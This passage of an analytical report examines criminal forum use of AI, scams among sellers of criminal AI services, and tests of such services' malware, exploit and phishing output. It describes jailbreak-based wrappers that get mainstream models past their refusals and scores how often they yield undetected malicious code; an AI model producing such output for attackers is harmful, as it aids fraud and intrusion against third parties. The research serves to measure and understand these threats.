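The original data ended on December 10, 2025, just before a period of rapid change in AI-assisted programming, so the team repeated the search up to July 10, 2026. This added 77,395 threads, bringing the total since ChatGPT's release to 175,290. If all the additional threads were new, and not older ones that CrimeBB had added in the meantime, matching threads were appearing at about 11,000 a month over those seven months, compared with 2,600 earlier.

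From January 2026, forum members took up Claude for coding on a large scale, much as legitimate programmers did. They used it overwhelmingly for the ordinary software an illegal business needs, and seldom for code specific to cybercrime. Newcomers still complained that they couldn't get anything useful out of it. Others said they had finished a program with AI's help but complained that they couldn't make money from it. Members also reported falling prices for software work. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest January-February 2026* (2026) similarly describes criminal adoption in those months as widespread but uneven.

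As demand grew, the researchers noticed a rise in obvious scams. The sellers generally offered to resell access to Claude, or upgrades to its more expensive plans, that they did not have. Each of these offers would count as an AI-related listing in an industry total.

The evidence for this period is thinner than for the earlier one. The team read 575 threads, and 548 of them came from the language model's flags, so at most 27 came only from the other two samples. In the first round, 600 threads came from samples drawn without the model. The update's main finding, that people were using AI to code, therefore depends almost entirely on a method that favours talk about coding. A separate keyword count supports that finding, since the number of threads mentioning Claude rose rapidly in early 2026. But the sample was poorly suited to showing any other changes, such as in how romance scammers used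 AI.

### Fraud talk on Dread, and a study of 160 threads

Sundriyal and colleagues sorted nine Dread communities into six stages of fraud, from acquiring technical tools to laundering the proceeds, and searched them for 32 AI-related expressions. They found 1,102 matching posts and comments, or 0.3% of the total. Of these, 682 were in the hacking community and just eight were in communities assigned to the last two stages, attacking banks and laundering money.

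Only eight of the 1,102 matches came from the last two stages, but those stages also had only 4.7% of all posts and comments. If people there had mentioned AI as often as the average for all nine communities, there would have been about 52 matches. The hacking community raises that average a lot, and without it the expected number is about 24. So people in the last two stages mentioned AI about a third as often as people elsewhere on the fraud side of Dread, which is a real difference but a much smaller one than eight out of 1,102 suggests.

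Most of the 32 search expressions are names, such as ChatGPT, Stable Diffusion and WormGPT, and plain "AI" is not among the terms that produced matches. A post saying "I got AI to write the letter to the bank" would not have been counted. Unlike the search by Hughes and colleagues, this one was built for precision, which also helps explain its low totals. The data end in January 2026, so they can't show whether the spread of Claude reached the fraudsters.

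Names of criminal AI services, including WormGPT and FraudGPT, came up 109 times in nearly eight years of posts. Sundriyal and colleagues consider this a measurable presence, but found no evidence that the tools had changed the later stages of fraud. In the communities that trade in stolen card data, where AI rarely came up, posts about AI drew a median of eight comments, compared with four for other posts. There was no difference in the hacking community. The researchers attribute the extra replies to novelty, since people treat AI as routine where it is common. If so, a burst of replies under an AI listing is weak evidence that buyers find the product useful.

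In an earlier, smaller study, *What hackers talk about when they talk about AI* (February 2026), Dupont, Whelan and Paquette analysed 160 threads that security companies had scraped from forums. According to Hughes and colleagues, most of the discussion was about jailbreaking or adopting mainstream tools, with very little successful use of purpose-built criminal ones. Many members were sceptical. Sophos' *AI in the underground* also reports scepticism among forum users, along with many unvalidated claims.

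Help Net Security's *AI is becoming part of everyday criminal workflows*, which appears to be about the same 160 threads, describes more capable users who rehearsed phone scams with chatbots and varied the wording of spam to get past filters. A researcher interviewed there suggests measuring the share of all advertised criminal products that use AI, which would at least supply the denominator that the industry counts lack. The researcher reasons that sellers have no motive to hide their use of AI, since it helps them compete, and adds that "advertising does not mean adoption". The share would probably overstate how much AI is in use, because sellers also have a motive to claim AI where there is hardly any. Hughes and colleagues saw quite trivial products advertised as made with AI's help.

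### The argument from silence

All of this means that researchers could have seen little success even if there was more. Hughes and colleagues use an argument from silence to conclude that there was little. If AI had brought criminals large gains, they argue, there would be signs of it on the forums, and there aren't.

The argument rests on how these communities have behaved before. When a tool was useful but hard to operate, some members made money by setting it up for others, and later by renting it out as a service. Someone with a repeatable way to use AI to attack companies could sell guides, tools or support, and would be widely admired. AI is also fashionable, which helps sell things. Yet the team found no serious malware for sale with a built-in language model, no market for AI agents that run criminal servers, and hardly any sharing of prompts apart from jailbreaks.

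The comparison with spam and passive-income schemes makes this more than guesswork. There the researchers found guides, shared methods and people selling services. So members do talk about AI when it makes them money, at least in that line of business.

The researchers concede some of the possible objections. Open forums leave out invitation-only groups and private conversations, and people who use AI effectively may have little reason to post their results. Some communities may have moved to Discord, Telegram or YouTube. The team answers that a real breakthrough elsewhere would have spread to the forums, which are still large and active. That seems reasonable for a method that many people know, but less so for one that only a few people are using profitably. One forum member quoted in the study made the same point about AI-generated influencers, saying that the few people who succeed with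 them would never want to attract attention.

A decline in posts is also hard to interpret without knowing what people said beforehand. In the study, talk about using AI to write articles peaked early and then declined, and the researchers suggest that people stopped discussing the methods because they worked. Talk about criminal AI services declined too, but the researchers don't interpret that as success. These readings may be consistent, because members reported good results with article writing before they went quiet, but mostly bad results with the criminal services.

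The absence of a special market may also mean that nobody needs one. When forum members asked for bots that could browse websites like a human, others generally told them to use the AI companies' own products. A criminal who is happy with an ordinary Claude subscription has no reason to buy a guide or a modified tool. The main visible trace might then be the trade in accounts, and the researchers did see many accounts for sale. This is probably the most serious objection, because it would apply even to very large gains.

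ReliaQuest, by contrast, reports a broad underground market around AI access and related services. An expert quoted in Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) says that users of hacker forums regularly compare models and share prompting strategies, which is nearly the opposite of what Hughes and colleagues found. The disagreement may come from differences in the forums, the dates, or what counts as a strategy. Neither ReliaQuest nor the expert provides a sample that outsiders could use to check these claims.

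Flashpoint explains the silence differently. According to SiliconANGLE, it believes much of the tooling has disappeared from public view because criminals now run modified models privately. This could be true, and Google Threat Intelligence Group did report productivity gains among attackers in late 2025. But if an analyst treats both a growing number of posts and disappearing tools as evidence of adoption, no result could count against that conclusion. And if the tools have gone private, the 22 million posts can't measure them.

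In the 2026 update, Hughes and colleagues report more AI-specific services than before, such as removing the watermarks that mainstream models add to images. They also report heavy demand for AI "skills", which members were both requesting and advertising. By their own test, this sort of secondary market should appear when a technology becomes useful. So far it seems to consist mainly of small services, account resale and scams. They still say that up to mid-2026 there was no empirical evidence of AI causing major structural disruption on the hacking side of cybercrime. *Beyond the Hype*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, likewise says that AI is not yet fundamentally reinventing cybercrime.

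Both statements are about cybercrime as a whole, where the argument from silence is strongest. If AI had given thousands of forum members new abilities, it would be hard to keep that off the forums for three years. But a dozen skilled people who never posted there could have gained a great deal from AI without changing any of these counts.

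## Judging whether the seller will deliver: fraud among criminals and test purchases

A count of listings includes sellers who never meant to deliver anything. For AI services, the only evidence of how common these sellers are is a few cases and complaints. Researchers and police have tested other criminal goods and services more systematically, with very mixed results. Fewer than one in five advertisers of email hacking tried to do the job, while more than nine in ten parcels from a drug market contained the right drug.

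### Why criminals are easy to cheat

A buyer of faulty malware can't go to the shop, the card company or a court, as the buyer of a faulty laptop can. Wixey, in *The scammers who scam scammers on cybercrime forums*, adds that sellers are more or less anonymous, cryptocurrency payments are hard to trace, and most safeguards are optional. Forum members may also be too trusting, because the sites are fairly exclusive and criminals tend not to see themselves as potential victims.

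The crudest fraud is the "rip-and-run", in which a seller takes the money and stops answering. Other sellers deliver something worse than they advertised. One member of Exploit paid $200 to have a program, presumably malware, combined with a PDF document, but the seller only gave the program a PDF icon. Another member pointed out that sellers like this hope their customers don't understand what they are paying for.

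Judging a product is particularly hard for buyers of AI tools, since many of them are beginners. A beginner can see that a chatbot has produced a page of code but can't tell whether the code works or whether an antivirus program would catch it. A skilled programmer could tell, but has less need of the tool. A product that works can also harm the customer. Wixey found several complaints about malware with a hidden back door that let its author steal from the customer. The operator of an AI service may not need a back door, because customers type their plans into the service.

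### The lemons argument

In 1970 the economist George Akerlof explained how doubts about quality can ruin a market. His example was used cars, where a bad one is a "lemon", but the reasoning applies just as well to criminal AI services. Suppose a working tool is worth $200 to a buyer, a fake is worth nothing, and 40% of the tools on sale work. Buyers can't tell which are which, so the average tool is worth

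0.4 × $200 + 0.6 × $0 = $80

and a sensible buyer pays no more than that. Honest sellers have to pay for computing power and a backend model, and they need $100. They leave, only fakes remain, and buyers who realise this stop paying altogether. A sale at $150 would have suited both the buyer and the honest seller, but the seller had no way to prove that the tool worked. With these prices, honest sellers stay only if at least half of the tools work, since 0.5 × $200 = $100.

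In Akerlof's general version, the market fails even if no goods are fake. Suppose quality, q, is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Sellers accept any price above q and buyers would pay up to 1.5q, so every item is worth more to a buyer than to its owner. But at a price p, only owners of items with quality below p will sell. The average quality on offer is then p/2, so buyers will pay at most 1.5 × p/2 = 0.75p. That is less than p at any price, so nobody trades.

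In *Nobody Sells Gold for the Price of Silver* (2009), Herley and Florêncio applied this argument to criminal markets. They drew on other people's studies of IRC channels, an older kind of group chat, where members offered stolen card numbers, phishing kits and similar goods. Card numbers sold for between $0.50 and $12, even when thousands of dollars were available on the card. From these low prices, they concluded that the goods must be hard to turn into money and that many sellers must be rippers. On one channel, 22% of the card numbers people posted failed a simple arithmetic check that every real card number passes.

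Sellers had no convincing way to show that they were not scammers. One posted a screenshot of a hacked bank account containing $21,431.18, but anyone can edit a number in a screenshot.

Herley and Florêncio describe the cost of fraud as a tax on every purchase. In their example, the average loss per stolen card is $350 and banks block 90% of the fraud, so a genuine card is worth $35 to the buyer. If cards sell for $3.50 and buyers insist on doubling their money, they must expect to get back $7 per card. Only 20% of the cards ($7 / $35) can then be genuine, and rippers are selling the other 80%. This figure depends heavily on the assumptions. If banks block 95% of the fraud, a genuine card is worth $17.50 and the rippers' share falls to 60%. Herley and Florêncio could not measure the real share because none of the studies they used had observed a completed sale.

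They also argue that the tax splits criminals into two groups. People who find a reliable partner avoid the tax by continuing to deal with that partner in private, which leaves the public channels to newcomers, people with nowhere else to sell, and rippers. If the same is true of AI tools, public listings exaggerate what is for sale but leave out the best tools, which are traded among people who already trust each other.

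The argument probably applies less strongly today. The IRC channels had almost no reputation system, and a seller exposed as a ripper could pick a new nickname and start again. Modern forums have escrow, ratings and moderators who settle disputes. Wixey acknowledges that times have changed but still considers criminal markets a perfect breeding ground for scammers. Yet trade does take place on some of them, including $50 million in sales on Hansa, so buyers must have found ways to trust at least some sellers.

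The point about gold and silver is also weaker for software. A thief can empty a card only once, so selling it for 50 cents means giving up the $2,000, but the operator of an AI service can rent it to 200 people and still use it. A low price alone is therefore not very suspicious. It is odd when the seller promises something very valuable, such as complete attack plans for $100 a month, though a seller might reasonably prefer a steady income to the risks of carrying out the attacks.

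### Losses on three forums

In 2022, Wixey, a researcher at the security company Sophos, reviewed a year of complaints on three forums. Exploit and XSS are long-established Russian-language forums, and BreachForums is an English-language forum that had opened that April. Exploit keeps a separate list of cases that its moderators have confirmed. The totals include only complaints that mentioned a sum of money.

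| Forum | Complaints | Total claimed | Median claim | Largest claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit, open cases | 211 | $1,021,998 | $600 | $160,000 |
| Exploit, confirmed cases | 236 | $863,324 | $500 | $150,000 |
| XSS | 120 | $509,901 | $500 | $160,000 |
| BreachForums | 21 | $143,722 | $200 | $134,000 |

The claims total just over $2.5 million, but a few very large ones account for much of that. On BreachForums, a single claim of $134,000 makes up 93% of the amount claimed, and the other 20 average less than $500. A typical loss is about what a few months of a criminal AI service would cost. People also complained about much smaller amounts, in one case $2, so even a $10 tool could provoke a complaint.

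The figures show that fraud is common, but not what share of sellers are frauds, because nobody knows how many sales went smoothly. Many victims probably never complain, but some complaints are false, and moderators banned some of the people who made them. One seller alleged that a buyer threatened to call him a scammer unless he handed over more stolen data for free.

### How sellers earn trust, and how they fake it

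Forum administrators recommend escrow, in which a third party, called a guarantor or middleman, holds the buyer's money until the buyer confirms that the goods are as described. Some forums ban members who refuse to use escrow. A seller who agrees to it probably intends to deliver something, since a scammer gains nothing from money that a third party is holding. But the guarantor may be an impostor. Scammers register chat names nearly identical to real administrators' names, and Exploit's administrators built a tool for checking whether a name is genuine.

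Escrow also works better for a single sale than for a subscription. A customer may release the money after the chatbot's first good answer, and the jailbreak behind it may stop working a week later. Something similar happened to an XSS member who rented malware from a website. The malware worked for two days, then the control panel disappeared, and the site's owner disappeared soon after.

Some forums let sellers leave a deposit with the administrators, who can use it to repay cheated customers. This gives a seller something to lose, but only up to the size of the deposit. A seller with $500 on deposit who collects $100 from each of 20 customers can disappear and still be $1,500 ahead. A deposit also protects customers only if the forum holding it is real. Wixey found a group of 20 fake criminal marketplaces that the same person or group had apparently built to collect a $100 "activation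 fee" from each visitor. In a separate case, a scammer sent a victim to a fake forum, where the victim lost $350 in deposit and registration fees.

Good reviews show that customers were satisfied only if real customers wrote them. Some sellers use several accounts to raise their own scores, which is known as "alt repping". Others work in pairs. One scammer befriends the buyer, then recommends a colleague who can supposedly do the work, and both disappear with the money. A review is more convincing if its author has a long history of unrelated posts and describes a particular task and what the tool produced.

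A new product has no reviews, so sellers often give away vouch copies, which are free samples for forum members who agree to post a public review. The review is evidence that at least one person received something. But the seller chose the reviewer, who paid nothing and may be hoping for more free products.

A free trial may also differ from the product that customers buy. *From Mirai to Gorilla* (Weyns, Ferrero and colleagues, 2026) studied Gorilla, a service for launching denial-of-service attacks. Paying customers' attacks came partly from a network of hijacked devices, which the free trial didn't use. Trial attacks peaked at 300 megabits per second, while a single paid attack reached almost 13,000. An AI seller could easily make the trial better than the paid service instead, by answering trial questions with an expensive model and paying customers' questions with a cheap one. The free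 queries that come with MessiahGPT and DarkGPT are therefore useful for judging the trial, but they are somewhat weaker evidence about the subscription.

When a deal goes wrong, the buyer can take it to arbitration by opening a thread, naming the seller and posting evidence. A moderator then gives the seller a deadline to reply, usually 24 hours. Sellers rarely admit fault and pay. More often they dispute the claim or say nothing, and moderators ban many who don't reply. Wixey saw banned scammers pay a new registration fee and start again under another name, so a clean record may mean only that the account is new.

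Arbitration threads are very useful to an analyst because they contain details that criminals are normally careful not to reveal. The forums require proof, so angry customers post private chats, payment records and even source code. If an analyst can't buy an AI tool, a dispute about it is probably the best available evidence of what customers received. The absence of disputes is much weaker evidence, since it could mean that the customers are happy or that there are no customers.

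An old account is reassuring because its owner has avoided a ban for years and would lose a valuable reputation by cheating, but someone else may now be using it. Scammers have built copies of Exploit under misspelled addresses such as "explolt", probably to collect passwords, and they could use a stolen account for further fraud. Criminals with real reputations have also faced accusations of cheating. It helps to check whether an old account has traded in this kind of product before or has suddenly started selling AI after years of silence.

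### DarkBERT, DarkBARD and buyers' complaints

DarkBERT and DarkBARD are the best-known suspected scams among criminal AI services. CanadianKingpin12 advertised them in July 2023 on a Telegram channel called Cashflow Cartel, for $110 and $100 a month respectively. The same post offered FraudGPT for $90 a month and DarkGPT for a single payment of $200. The channel's administrator claimed to be only reselling the services and did not clearly explain how they differed. The post disappeared after about a week. The names were borrowed from Google's chatbot Bard and from DarkBERT, an earlier research model that a security company trained on text from the dark web.

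In 2023, Sancho and Ciancaglini thought the seller of these products was most likely using stolen accounts to pass customers' questions to ChatGPT or Bard. A year later, in *Surging Hype*, they wrote that several signs had suggested DarkBERT was "just a scam". Under the first explanation, customers would still get answers, even if the product wasn't what the seller described, whereas under the second they would get nothing.

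The evidence fits both explanations. The seller probably never had four separate models, but might have advertised a single wrapper under four names in the same vague way. A ripper would be expected to disappear quickly, but an honest seller might also have panicked at the publicity. WormGPT's developer, who did have paying customers, blamed media attention when he closed the service. There is no believable report from anyone who paid for DarkBERT or DarkBARD. It is reasonable to reject the claim that they were new criminal models and to leave open whether buyers received a working login. Later advertisements for a "DarkBERT" with a voice option don't settle that question, since anyone could have reused the name.

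A BreachForums member who claimed to have tested Evil-GPT, a $10 tool advertised there, reported that it seemed to need an OpenAI key, the code that gives a program paid access to the company's models. This suggested that the tool was a wrapper rather than a new model. Another member replied that it wasn't necessarily useless, and Sancho and Ciancaglini agree that it could be a bargain if it came with working jailbreaks and a key that nobody could trace to the customer. The complaint casts doubt on the seller's description, but it is also some evidence that buyers received something.

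Researchers at Indiana University paid for AI services that never arrived, and some sellers in 2026 offered access to Claude that they did not have. In *Surging Hype*, Sancho and Ciancaglini conclude that most advertisements for criminal language models are either for jailbreak services or outright scams. They don't say how many are of each kind, so we can't work out a rate of fraud from their conclusion.

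### Hiring 27 email hackers

In *Hack for Hire* (2019), Mirian, DeBlasio and colleagues tried to hire people who advertised that they could break into Gmail accounts. They found 27 services by browsing forums, searching Google and asking the abuse teams of large internet companies. For each order they invented a victim with an email account full of realistic messages, a website, and a spouse or colleague whom a hacker might impersonate. Google helped monitor the accounts, so the team could see every login attempt rather than rely on sellers' claims.

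Ten services never replied. Nine declined the job, some saying that they no longer hacked Gmail, although their advertisements still offered it. Three appeared to be pure scams. The remaining five tried to break in, mostly by sending the victim phishing emails, and four succeeded at least once.

So 22 of the 27 services did nothing, but only three of those were clearly fraudulent. The rate of fraud depends on which sellers one counts:

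- 3 of 27, or 11%, of all the services contacted;
- 3 of 17, or 18%, of those that replied;
- 3 of 8, or 38%, of those that were willing to take the job.

The right figure for estimating how many listings have a working service behind them is 5 of 27, or 19%. Abandoned advertisements lowered that number more than fraud did. The same could easily happen with AI listings, because a thread from 2023 can stay online long after its seller has left.

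One of the scams would work well for selling a fake AI product. The website asked for the victim's email address and showed a progress bar over a background styled after *The Matrix*. At 100%, it claimed to have captured the password and asked for money to decrypt it. Google's records showed no attempt to access the account. Another seller advertised payment on delivery but demanded the full price in advance, then asked for more money to get past the security code sent to the victim's phone. The team paid and heard nothing further.

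Even the real services often charged more than they advertised. The five successful break-ins had advertised prices between $92 and $460. Two cost the advertised price, while another rose from $123 to $383. The increases may not have been dishonest, since hackers raised their prices when they discovered that the accounts had an extra layer of security.

All five services that tried to break in advertised in Russian. The sample included only five English-language services, too few to show that they are generally worse, but a team that tested only those would have concluded that the whole trade was fake. Google's *Countering hack-for-hire groups* describes a hacking service that Google had watched attack people's email accounts for five years. The group had a public website and claimed good reviews on Russian forums, which could easily have been dismissed as ordinary sales talk.

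### Measuring attacks for hire

Denial-of-service attacks are easier to test, because a researcher can order one against their own server and measure the traffic. Kopp, Santanna and colleagues (2019) did this with four popular services in *DDoS Hide & Seek*. One service advertised 80 to 100 gigabits per second for its $178.84 premium plan. The team launched two attacks with that plan, which peaked at about 20 and 10 gigabits per second, so the stronger attack reached about a quarter of the lowest advertised rate.

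The same service sold a cheap plan for $19.83 and promised 8 to 12 gigabits per second. Attacks with this plan peaked at about 7, close to the promised range, although most were much weaker. The premium plan cost nine times as much for roughly three times the peak traffic. Both plans produced real attack traffic, but the seller exaggerated the premium plan far more.

These results rest on very few attacks. The larger premium attack overloaded the team's own connection, so it may have been stronger than the team could measure. But the published figures may overstate how reliably sellers deliver, because they cover only attacks that produced a meaningful amount of traffic. DE-CIX, the internet exchange operator where Kopp worked, said some of its test orders had no effect.

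An attack at a quarter of the advertised strength can still do damage. Kopp and colleagues say that traffic on the scale they measured is enough to take down web services. An analyst who finds that a seller exaggerated fourfold has shown that the seller is unreliable, but still has to assess how much harm the delivered attack can do.

Gorilla's operators were more truthful. They published the number of attacks running on their system, and Weyns and colleagues found it accurate when they checked it against commands they had intercepted by posing as one of the hijacked devices. The menu described the attacks themselves less accurately. A customer who chose "UDP bypass" got a plain flood of traffic, while "UDP fivem" triggered the bypass attack. The researchers suspect that the operators were switching methods behind the scenes to get better results.

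Weyns and colleagues saw only 220 hijacked devices taking part in an attack on their own server, too few to produce the power that Gorilla had shown elsewhere. Central servers were supplying much of the traffic. Someone selling a wrapper as a new criminal model may likewise misdescribe the technology and still give customers a useful result. However, the researchers chose Gorilla because it was unusually successful and had lasted far longer than most of its competitors, so it is not a typical seller.

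### Drugs in the laboratory

Drug listings have done better in several tests. Barratt, Coomber and colleagues (2024), in *How accurate are drug cryptomarket listings*, examined 38 purchases that Australian police made from ten sellers on one Tor market in 2016 and 2017. Laboratory tests found the advertised drug in 35 of them, or 92%. Of those 35, 26 were within 10% of the advertised weight or number of pills, five were below that range and four were above it.

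Every seller who gave a purity figure exaggerated it. Cocaine advertised as 95% pure was 72% to 74% pure, and a pill advertised as containing 250 milligrams of MDMA had 104. Purity could also vary between orders from the same seller. Police bought heroin twice from one listing, a month apart, and one sample was 18% pure while the other was 73%. One good review of an AI service may similarly be a poor guide to what later buyers will get, because the operator can change the backend model at any time.

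Barratt and colleagues also summarise earlier tests. In one, users of drug markets sent 219 samples to a testing service, and the main substance matched the description in 91%. That figure leaves out orders that never arrived, because buyers could only send in drugs they had received. In another, researchers bought nine "new psychoactive substances", recently invented drugs that were still legal, and only one contained what the seller had advertised.

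### Why some listings are more accurate

The drug results suggest that sellers are most accurate about things that customers can check. Anyone can weigh a parcel, and an experienced user will often notice if cocaine is something else. Hardly anyone can measure purity at home, and few people know what an obscure new substance should feel like. Some of the errors may be honest, since many sellers can't test their stock either. In the denial-of-service trade, Gorilla's customers could use public websites to measure the strength of an attack, but they had no similar way to check which method the operators had used.

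Working reviews probably help too. On a drug market, customers can compare sellers' ratings in one place, and the market can hold the payment until the parcel arrives. The evidence that this makes sellers more reliable is mixed, though. Filter's *Safer Drug Supply on the Dark Web?* reports on a comparison of 62,596 drug samples bought on such markets or in person. MDMA, cocaine and LSD from the markets were more likely to be what the seller claimed, but there was no difference for amphetamine or methamphetamine. The samples came from testing services in Spain and the Netherlands, so the result may partly reflect the quality of the local street supply.

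Repeat custom gives sellers a reason to be honest even where reviews are poor. Suppose an AI service charges $100 a month and costs its operator $20 a month per customer to run. A ripper makes $100 once, while an honest operator makes $80 a month and is ahead once the customer pays for a second month. With a lifetime licence, such as DarkGPT's at $200, the customer pays everything upfront, and each further month of service only costs the operator money. Monthly billing is therefore mildly reassuring, unless the seller expects to lose access to the backend model or attract the police before the next payment is due.

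The test purchases also differed in how the buyers chose their sellers. The team that hired email hackers contacted a wide range of advertisers and had little success, while the studies of attacks for hire began with popular or long-lived services. An unknown AI seller with one recent post is more like the 27 email hackers than Gorilla, but a service that has collected monthly payments for a year and has detailed reviews from established members is more like Gorilla.

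Some parts of an AI listing deserve more trust than others. Customers find out within minutes whether they can log in and whether the chatbot will answer a forbidden question, but they can't easily find out who made the model, what data it was trained on or whether the operator keeps their messages.

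## Testing the tools: what researchers obtained and what it produced

Even after a customer receives a login, somebody has to give the tool tasks and check the results to find out whether it works. *Malla* (Lin, Cui and colleagues, 2024) tested nine criminal AI services this way and is probably still the most detailed published test. The Indiana University Bloomington team collected the tools' answers in September and October 2023, so the results describe the models of 2023. Security companies have tested newer services since then, but mostly with a handful of requests.

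### From 13,353 listings to nine tools

The researchers searched nine markets and forums with 145 keywords related to language models and collected 13,353 listings. GPT-4 picked out those likely to be for criminal AI services, and the team checked their text and images by hand. This left 25 listings, about one in 530 of those collected. One seller had posted 11 of them. Some listings advertised the same product, so the 25 covered 14 services.

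The team obtained nine of the 14 tools. It always asked for a free vouch copy before offering money, under guidelines drawn up with the university's ethics board. It received two for free and bought the other seven.

The sellers of WormGPT, FraudGPT and BLACKHATGPT took payment and sent nothing, although they had promised on their websites to email access automatically once the cryptocurrency arrived. DarkBERT's seller became suspicious when the team asked what the product could do, and refused to sell. The team also failed to obtain a fifth service, DarkBARD, but the study does not explain why.

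The team paid for ten services and received seven, a much better result than the team that hired email hackers had. But ten purchases are very few, so the true rate of non-delivery could plausibly be anywhere between 7% and 65%.

The team may also have paid an impostor rather than WormGPT's original developer. The shop advertised a "v4" and was still online in June 2024, ten months after the original developer had closed the project. The original WormGPT channel had publicly invited researchers to test the tool in July 2023, according to Krebs on Security. The failed purchase shows that someone was selling WormGPT fraudulently, but not that the original was a fraud.

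### How the team scored the answers

The team took its test requests from screenshots in the sellers' listings. These showed 45 requests for malicious material, and the team kept 31: 21 for programs in Python or C/C++, five for phishing emails and five for phishing websites. It submitted each request to each tool three times. Sellers presumably show off requests that their tools handle well, so this selection should, if anything, have made the tools look more capable than they are.

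Lin and colleagues then measured the answers in several ways:

- Format compliance is the share of answers that contain the right kind of thing at all. Software looked for a block of code or for typical openings of an email, such as "Dear".
- Compilability is the share of coding answers that a compiler or interpreter accepts. This software prepares a program to run, and it rejects code that breaks the rules of the programming language. The equivalent for websites is validity, which means that the page passes a check of its code and opens in a browser.
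- Readability applies to emails. The team used the Gunning Fog index, which is 0.4 × (average words per sentence + percentage of words with three or more syllables), and passed emails that scored 12 or less. An email with 15 words per sentence and 10% long words scores 0.4 × (15 + 10) = 10.
- Evasiveness is the share of answers that pass all the earlier checks and also escape detection. The detectors were VirusTotal, which runs a file through many antivirus products, for code and websites, and the spam filter OOPSpam for emails.

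All of these are shares of the total number of answers, so a refusal counts as a failure on every measure.

| Service | Asking price | Answer contains code | Code compiles | Code compiles, undetected | Email readable, undetected | Website valid, undetected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EscapeGPT | $64.98 a month | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| DarkGPT | $0.78 for 50 messages | 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.13 | 0.33 |
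| Evil-GPT | $10 | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.27 | 0.13 |
| WolfGPT | $150 | 0.89 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.13 |
| CodeGPT | 10 forum tokens | 0.52 | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.00 | 0.13 |
| FreedomGPT | $10 for 100 messages | 0.90 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.13 | 0.00 |
| BadGPT | $120 a month | 0.35 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.00 | 0.13 |
| MakerGPT | 10 forum tokens | 0.24 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.00 | 0.13 |
| XXXGPT | $90 a month | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.27 |

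### Why the scores differ so much

EscapeGPT produced code that compiled and went undetected about two-thirds of the time, while XXXGPT did so in 5% of answers, or about three out of 63. Yet the team traced both services to the same OpenAI model, GPT-3.5. The main difference is that most of XXXGPT's answers contained no code, which suggests that its jailbreak was failing and the model was refusing.

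FreedomGPT, by contrast, ran on an uncensored model and supplied code 90% of the time, but less than a quarter of that code compiled. A tester who only checked whether a service answers forbidden questions would rate FreedomGPT far above XXXGPT and nearly level with DarkGPT, whose code compiled three times as often.

No tool was good at everything. WolfGPT was best at emails, perhaps because its emails were short. They averaged 67 words, compared with 196 for the other services, and shorter emails contain fewer of the typical spam words that OOPSpam weighs heavily. EscapeGPT's websites were all valid and undetected, while only about a third of the other services' sites worked in a browser.

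Price was a poor guide to quality. BadGPT cost $120 a month and did badly on all three kinds of task, while Evil-GPT cost $10 and came third on code. The pricing schemes differed too much to calculate a proper correlation, since some sellers charged by the month, some by the message and some only once. Reviews were a slightly better guide. Evil-GPT, WolfGPT, FreedomGPT and DarkGPT all had consistently positive feedback, and three of them were among the top four for code.

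By March 2024, none of the four best products in the study was available. OpenAI had withdrawn the models behind DarkGPT, Evil-GPT and WolfGPT in January, and EscapeGPT's website was gone. But 24 of the 25 listings were still up, and a count of listings that month would have included all four products.

### Undetected code may do nothing

Sellers like to promise malware that antivirus products won't detect. WormGPT's developer told a forum member in July 2023 that its code would "99% sure" get past most of them, Krebs on Security reported. This promise is easier to keep than it sounds, because antivirus products mostly look for code and behaviour that resemble known malware. A program that does nothing harmful will usually pass, and so will one that is meant to do harm but contains a mistake.

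Compiling doesn't show that a program works either, because a compiler only checks whether the code follows the rules of the language.

Lin and colleagues knew this and had two security professionals examine 30 programs that had compiled and escaped detection. Half came from the nine services and half from free chatbots that people had set up on public platforms. Four of the 30 were harmless and did things like process text. The other 26 had a malicious purpose, such as deleting files or stealing browser cookies. This is decent evidence that most of the undetected code was at least an attempt at malware, but the study does not report running those 26 programs to see whether they worked.

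VirusTotal flagged one of DarkGPT's programs, a piece of ransomware, as a trojan that encrypts a victim's files. The detection counted against DarkGPT in the scores, but it is arguably stronger evidence that the tool could write something dangerous than most of the clean results, because an antivirus company thought the program looked like real malware.

### Trying the exploits

Some of the sellers' screenshots showed requests for exploits against specific, publicly catalogued flaws, so the team tested whether the resulting programs worked. Two of the flaws were in VICIdial, a free call-centre system. The team installed a vulnerable version on a PC and collected 50 programs from the nine services. Only 22 compiled, and none of those changed the system's databases without permission or revealed any data.

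Only five of them contained an attack of the right type. Most of the others just printed a description of the flaw or downloaded a web page about it. Such a program can score well for compilability and evasiveness, and in a screenshot it would look like an exploit to a buyer who can't read code.

The failure is convincing evidence about these tools and these two flaws, but not about much else. Even if the 22 programs were independent attempts, a true success rate of about 13% would produce no successes one time in twenty. Because there were only two targets, the programs are weaker evidence than 22 independent attempts would be. The task was also unusually hard. The requests identified each flaw by a link to its catalogue entry, but the flaws date from 2022 and the OpenAI models behind most of the services were trained on text from 2021 or earlier, so the models probably had to guess what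 each flaw was.

A third flaw was in a Siemens device that the team did not have. The team added the 17 programs that compiled for that flaw to the other 22 and tried the attacks from all 39 on WebGoat, a training site built with deliberate weaknesses. Seven (18%) succeeded. The researchers chose the target, found where to attack it and entered the attacks themselves. The tools could produce textbook examples of an attack but could not adapt them to a real system.

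All seven successes came from XXXGPT and BadGPT, which were among the three worst services for code in the table. Seven successes are too few to conclude that those two were the best, but they show that ranking services by compilability and evasiveness can give a very different order from ranking them by results.

None of these findings apply to a service that runs on a 2026 model. Language models have become much better at programming since 2023, and attackers use the new ones. Biasini (2026), in *Keep going, bro. You’ve got this!*, analysed records of what attackers typed into coding tools such as Claude Code and Codex, which the security group Cisco Talos had collected from the attackers' machines. The method of the Indiana test is still useful, but its result of "none out of 22" is not evidence about current tools.

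### Showing people the phishing emails

SlashNext called the invoice email it got from WormGPT "remarkably persuasive". A reader of Krebs on Security commented that the email had "pretty much all the red flags for a phishing email". To settle disagreements like this, a researcher has to show such emails to people who don't know where they came from.

Lin and colleagues recruited 83 people in the United States through Amazon's crowdworking site. Each person judged whether each of nine emails and nine websites was phishing. The items were drawn at random from a mixture of phishing generated by the tools, phishing from before GPT-3.5, and genuine material.

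| | Tools' phishing | Ordinary phishing | Genuine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emails people called phishing | 78% | 69% | nearly 40% |
| Websites people called phishing | 73% | 58% | 45% |

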